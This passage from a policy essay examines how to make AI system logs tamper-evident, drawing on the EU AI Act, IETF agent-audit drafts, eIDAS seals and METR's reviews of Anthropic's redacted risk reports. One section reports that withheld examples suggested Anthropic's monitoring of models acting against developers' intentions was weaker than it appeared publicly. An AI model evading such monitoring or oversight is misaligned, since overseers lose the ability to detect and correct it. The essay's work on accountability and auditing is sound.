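The lender might object that competitors could copy its threshold, or that applicants could adjust their figures to reach it. The objection is stronger for the lender's fraud-blocking system, because if the log showed that the system checks transfers above $5,000, thieves would send $4,900. An entry about a security flaw could also help attackers if the lender published it before fixing the flaw.

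These are reasons to delay publication or limit the audience, not to omit the entry. The lender could publish a cryptographic commitment to the fraud rule now and reveal the rule a year after replacing it. Readers could then confirm that the lender hadn't changed the entry in the meantime. The regulator should see the rule from the start and approve the reason for withholding it, because a company that decides alone what counts as a trade secret will be tempted to hide its mistakes under that label.

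### What METR saw and the public didn't

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed private versions of company reports on AI risk. These reports were not signed logs, but they show how much a reader's conclusions can depend on what a company withholds.

Anthropic published a redacted risk report in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessing the danger that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who had checked every published sentence could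 still have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

Anthropic had the right to redact that review or veto its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. A regulator shouldn't accept such a veto, because an operator could use it to suppress the finding that matters most.

The same company report also described how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement left out how close the estimate was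 to two, though it wasn't false. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important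 to its conclusions except where noted.

People who have only the redacted documents can't tell which of them conceal something important. If Anthropic published a cryptographic commitment to each redacted passage, METR could confirm that it had read the same passage Anthropic committed to, and anyone could check the passage against the commitment if Anthropic released it later. Until then, the public would still depend on METR to judge whether the missing passages mattered.

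## What law and technical standards require of AI logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but it doesn't require signatures, public access or any way to detect tampering. Its logging articles don't rule out an ordinary database that the system's operator can edit.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The lender's scoring model would count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Its fraud-blocking system would not, since the same item excludes fraud detection. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that uses a model it built has both sets of duties.

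| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum |
| 21 | Provider | Give a competent authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |

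Article 12 requires the log to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For these systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't settle whether a lender's log must record a change of threshold like e3. An approval like e1 may fall outside the duty because a person makes it. As Zhao points out, Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

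If the duties had applied in 2026, the six-month minimum for keeping e2 would have ended on 8 March 2027, possibly before applicant A had found a lawyer. Financial institutions must keep these logs with their other regulatory records, which may mean keeping them longer. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator could still read how version 4.1 was meant to work long after the record of A's refusal had been deleted.

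The Act comes closest to requiring tamper protection in Article 15, under which high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That might cover an intruder who edits the log, but it doesn't cover the lender, because the lender is not a third party.

The Act gives authorities access to logs and requires them to keep what they receive confidential. Applicant A can ask for an explanation of the decision but has no right under the Act to inspect the log. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights obtain records through the market surveillance authority, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. An equality body could use this to request e5, the test of approval rates by age group. It should also request the original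 bytes, because a converted copy wouldn't match the signature.

The EU's AI Office can order operators of some AI systems to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The office can also fine operators for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These powers give operators a reason not to falsify logs, but a retention order can't recover entries that an operator rewrote before the order was issued.

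### When the duties start

The logging duties for Annex III uses, such as lending and hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly. The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, now apply from 2 August 2028.

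A system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of the same type and model get the same exemption. The lender could therefore keep running version 4.2 in 2029 without any logging duty under the Act, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. A dispute about whether it had done so would depend on records of modifications, which the exempt lender doesn't have to keep. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

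For Annex I products, the European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 21 where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. This power doesn't cover the deployer's duty in Article 26(6).

### The two logging standards

Once the EU has listed a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, an operator that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but most companies prefer it to proving compliance in their own way. A standard that required signed logs could therefore make them normal practice without any change to the Act.

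ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, reached the draft international standard stage in 2025. Its public summary describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, but doesn't mention signatures or hash chains. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but its public description includes no integrity requirements. In September 2026, Zhao found that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging.

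An operator that designs its recorder now is therefore guessing. It can reduce the risk by keeping signatures and checkpoints separate from the fields that describe each event, so it can change those fields later.

### The IETF drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A draft gains standing when a working group adopts it, and becomes a standard only if the IETF later publishes it as one.

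#### AUDIT

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session on forming a working group for auditing AI agents. Under the proposed charter, which Brooks (2026) quoted on a mailing list, the group would define an architecture, data formats, protocol extensions and advice on deployment. It would not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks, so even a successful group would leave open what an operator must log. In the same discussion, Thomas Fossati warned of considerable overlap with at least four existing groups.

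The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and no reason appears in the request's public history. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is still under development, with a revised version published on 7 September. It remains an individual proposal and is intended as an informational document, not a standard.

They give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out which agent was at fault, an auditor would need records from all of them. In the proposed design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. There are four types:

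- **Interaction records** hold prompts, replies and approvals.
- **Action records** hold what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorization transition records** show each change in what an agent may do.

The last type would suit the purchasing agent whose spending limit fell during a negotiation. An auditor could replay the changes to find the limit at the moment of purchase.

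The draft is less definite about who should hold the evidence. It calls for an independent service that signs the records and registers them in a transparency log like the one described in RFC 9943. But it also allows a deployment to omit the transparency log or to have each agent's operator run its own store. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the second option requires more trust in the operator. A lender that chose both options could still rewrite e3. Kühlewind and Birkholz also state that the design can't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the roles conspire.

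#### AIMS

AIMS, a draft on identity and permissions for AI agents, has progressed further. It began as a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. At the July meeting in Vienna, its supporters asked the WIMSE working group, which handles the identity of software services, to adopt it. According to the IETF minutes, several speakers were in favour, including one from OpenAI, and one objected that the draft conflates definitions. The group had adopted the draft by 9 September, but it is not yet a standard.

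*AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), the July text of the same draft, requires audit records to be "tamper-evident" and to include seven kinds of information, among them the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the action requested, the decision on whether to allow it, and the time. Each deployment sets its own retention period and compliance criteria. Zhao points out that the required fields include the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The lender's record could show that the agent approved a loan but omit the amount.

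The draft doesn't specify how to make records tamper-evident or who must be able to detect tampering, so a hash chain that the lender can recompute might satisfy it. Zhao explains that a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft binds only people who want to follow it and creates no legal duty.

Individual proposals try to fill the gap. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) pairs a signed permit for a request with a closure record that contains the hash of the request the system recorded as sent. An auditor can compare the two to detect whether the request changed between approval and dispatch. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a package of audit records for regulators to inspect. Its first page lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but this is only Sato's aim.

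| Document | Status | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9943 | Published by the IETF | Append-only log with signed receipts |
| AIMS | Working-group draft | Required, but no method specified |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft | Transparency log optional |
| Munoz | Individual draft | Signed records |
| Sato | Individual draft, due to expire on 24 November 2026 | Promises verifiable evidence for regulators |
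| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft international standard in 2025 | None in the public summary |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft European standard | Not publicly known |

### Seals, timestamps and ledgers in court

Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, a company's digital signature is an electronic seal, and only an individual can make an electronic signature. The lender's recorder therefore makes seals, while the head of credit risk makes signatures. The EU extended the regulation to electronic ledgers in 2024.

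A court can't reject any of these as evidence merely because they are electronic. The "qualified" versions, which meet the strictest requirements and depend on a supervised trust service provider, also carry a legal presumption that the other side can try to rebut.

| Qualified tool | What the law presumes | What a court must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | The data is intact and came from the seal's owner | Whether the owner sealed a rewritten version |
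| Timestamp | The date and time are correct and the data is intact | Who wrote the data |
| Ledger | The records are intact and in the right chronological order | Whether any event is missing |

None of the presumptions covers whether an entry is true. If the lender's seal or log isn't qualified, the court also has to decide how much weight it deserves, perhaps with the help of an expert who checks the keys and hashes.

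The presumption for seals can favour a dishonest operator. Suppose the lender rewrites e3 in November and adds a new qualified seal. A court would correctly presume that the data came from the lender and had not changed since sealing, but e3 would still be false. The regulator could rebut the lender's account with the checkpoint of 30 September. A qualified timestamp on that checkpoint would strengthen the regulator's case, because another organisation controls the clock.

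One or more qualified trust service providers have to create and manage a qualified ledger, so the lender can't turn its own log into one just by adding hashes. The lender could register its checkpoints in a qualified ledger to give their order legal weight, and it wouldn't have to hand over customers' data.

### Outside auditors in the United States

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Reuters also reported a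 deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

The Reuters report gives deadlines for safety teams, auditors and internal controls, but none specifically for logs. The standards for internal controls could still cover logs, and an outside auditor will need some record of what happened before the audit began. If the company wrote that record and could have changed it, the auditor will have to confirm it from another source.

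### Whether the law should require cryptographic logs

The case for a mandate is that people usually need a log when they have stopped trusting its owner. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on a European Commission website by the maker of an open-source signing tool, describes a hypothetical dispute eighteen months after an agent's action. However detailed the log is, it is still the operator's account of its own behaviour, and an outsider can't test it. The post concludes that the Act in effect requires records that strangers can verify. The Act's wording doesn't support that reading, and under the six-month minimum the operator could lawfully have deleted the log a year before the dispute. But the post makes a good argument for changing the rule, since operators with something to hide are the least likely to adopt witnessed checkpoints voluntarily.

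Opponents can point to cost. Signing itself is cheap, but registering keys, arranging witnesses, replacing hardware and training staff are expensive, and regulators need people who can check the results. A ten-person company would feel these costs much more than a bank. That is a good reason to exempt small or low-stakes systems, or to let small firms share a recording service, but a weak one for exempting a lender that decides thousands of applications a year.

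A law could also lock in the wrong technology. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show why a statute shouldn't name an algorithm, and Austria's flawed signature cards show how slowly businesses replace hardware. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring a specific result rather than a particular technology. Requiring only that logs be "tamper-evident" would allow a chain that only the operator can check. A better rule would require that someone independent of the operator be able to detect a change to any entry more than, say, a day old. Operators could comply by using witnesses, a transparency service or something not yet invented.

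The most serious objection to a signing mandate is that it could create false assurance. A valid hash chain can contain false records, as Dai and colleagues showed. A lender could also comply fully with a signing law and still leave applicant C out of the log. If courts or customers then treated the valid log as proof of good conduct, C would be worse off than with an unsigned log that everybody doubted. A mandate should therefore also require regular comparison with records the operator doesn't control, and compliance should not create a presumption that the log is complete or true.

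With those conditions, the case for a mandate is stronger for decisions that can seriously harm people. The EU could begin without amending the Act again. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the logging article, and could use them to recommend outside checks. European standards bodies could include the same checks in prEN 18229-1 before the duties start in December 2027.
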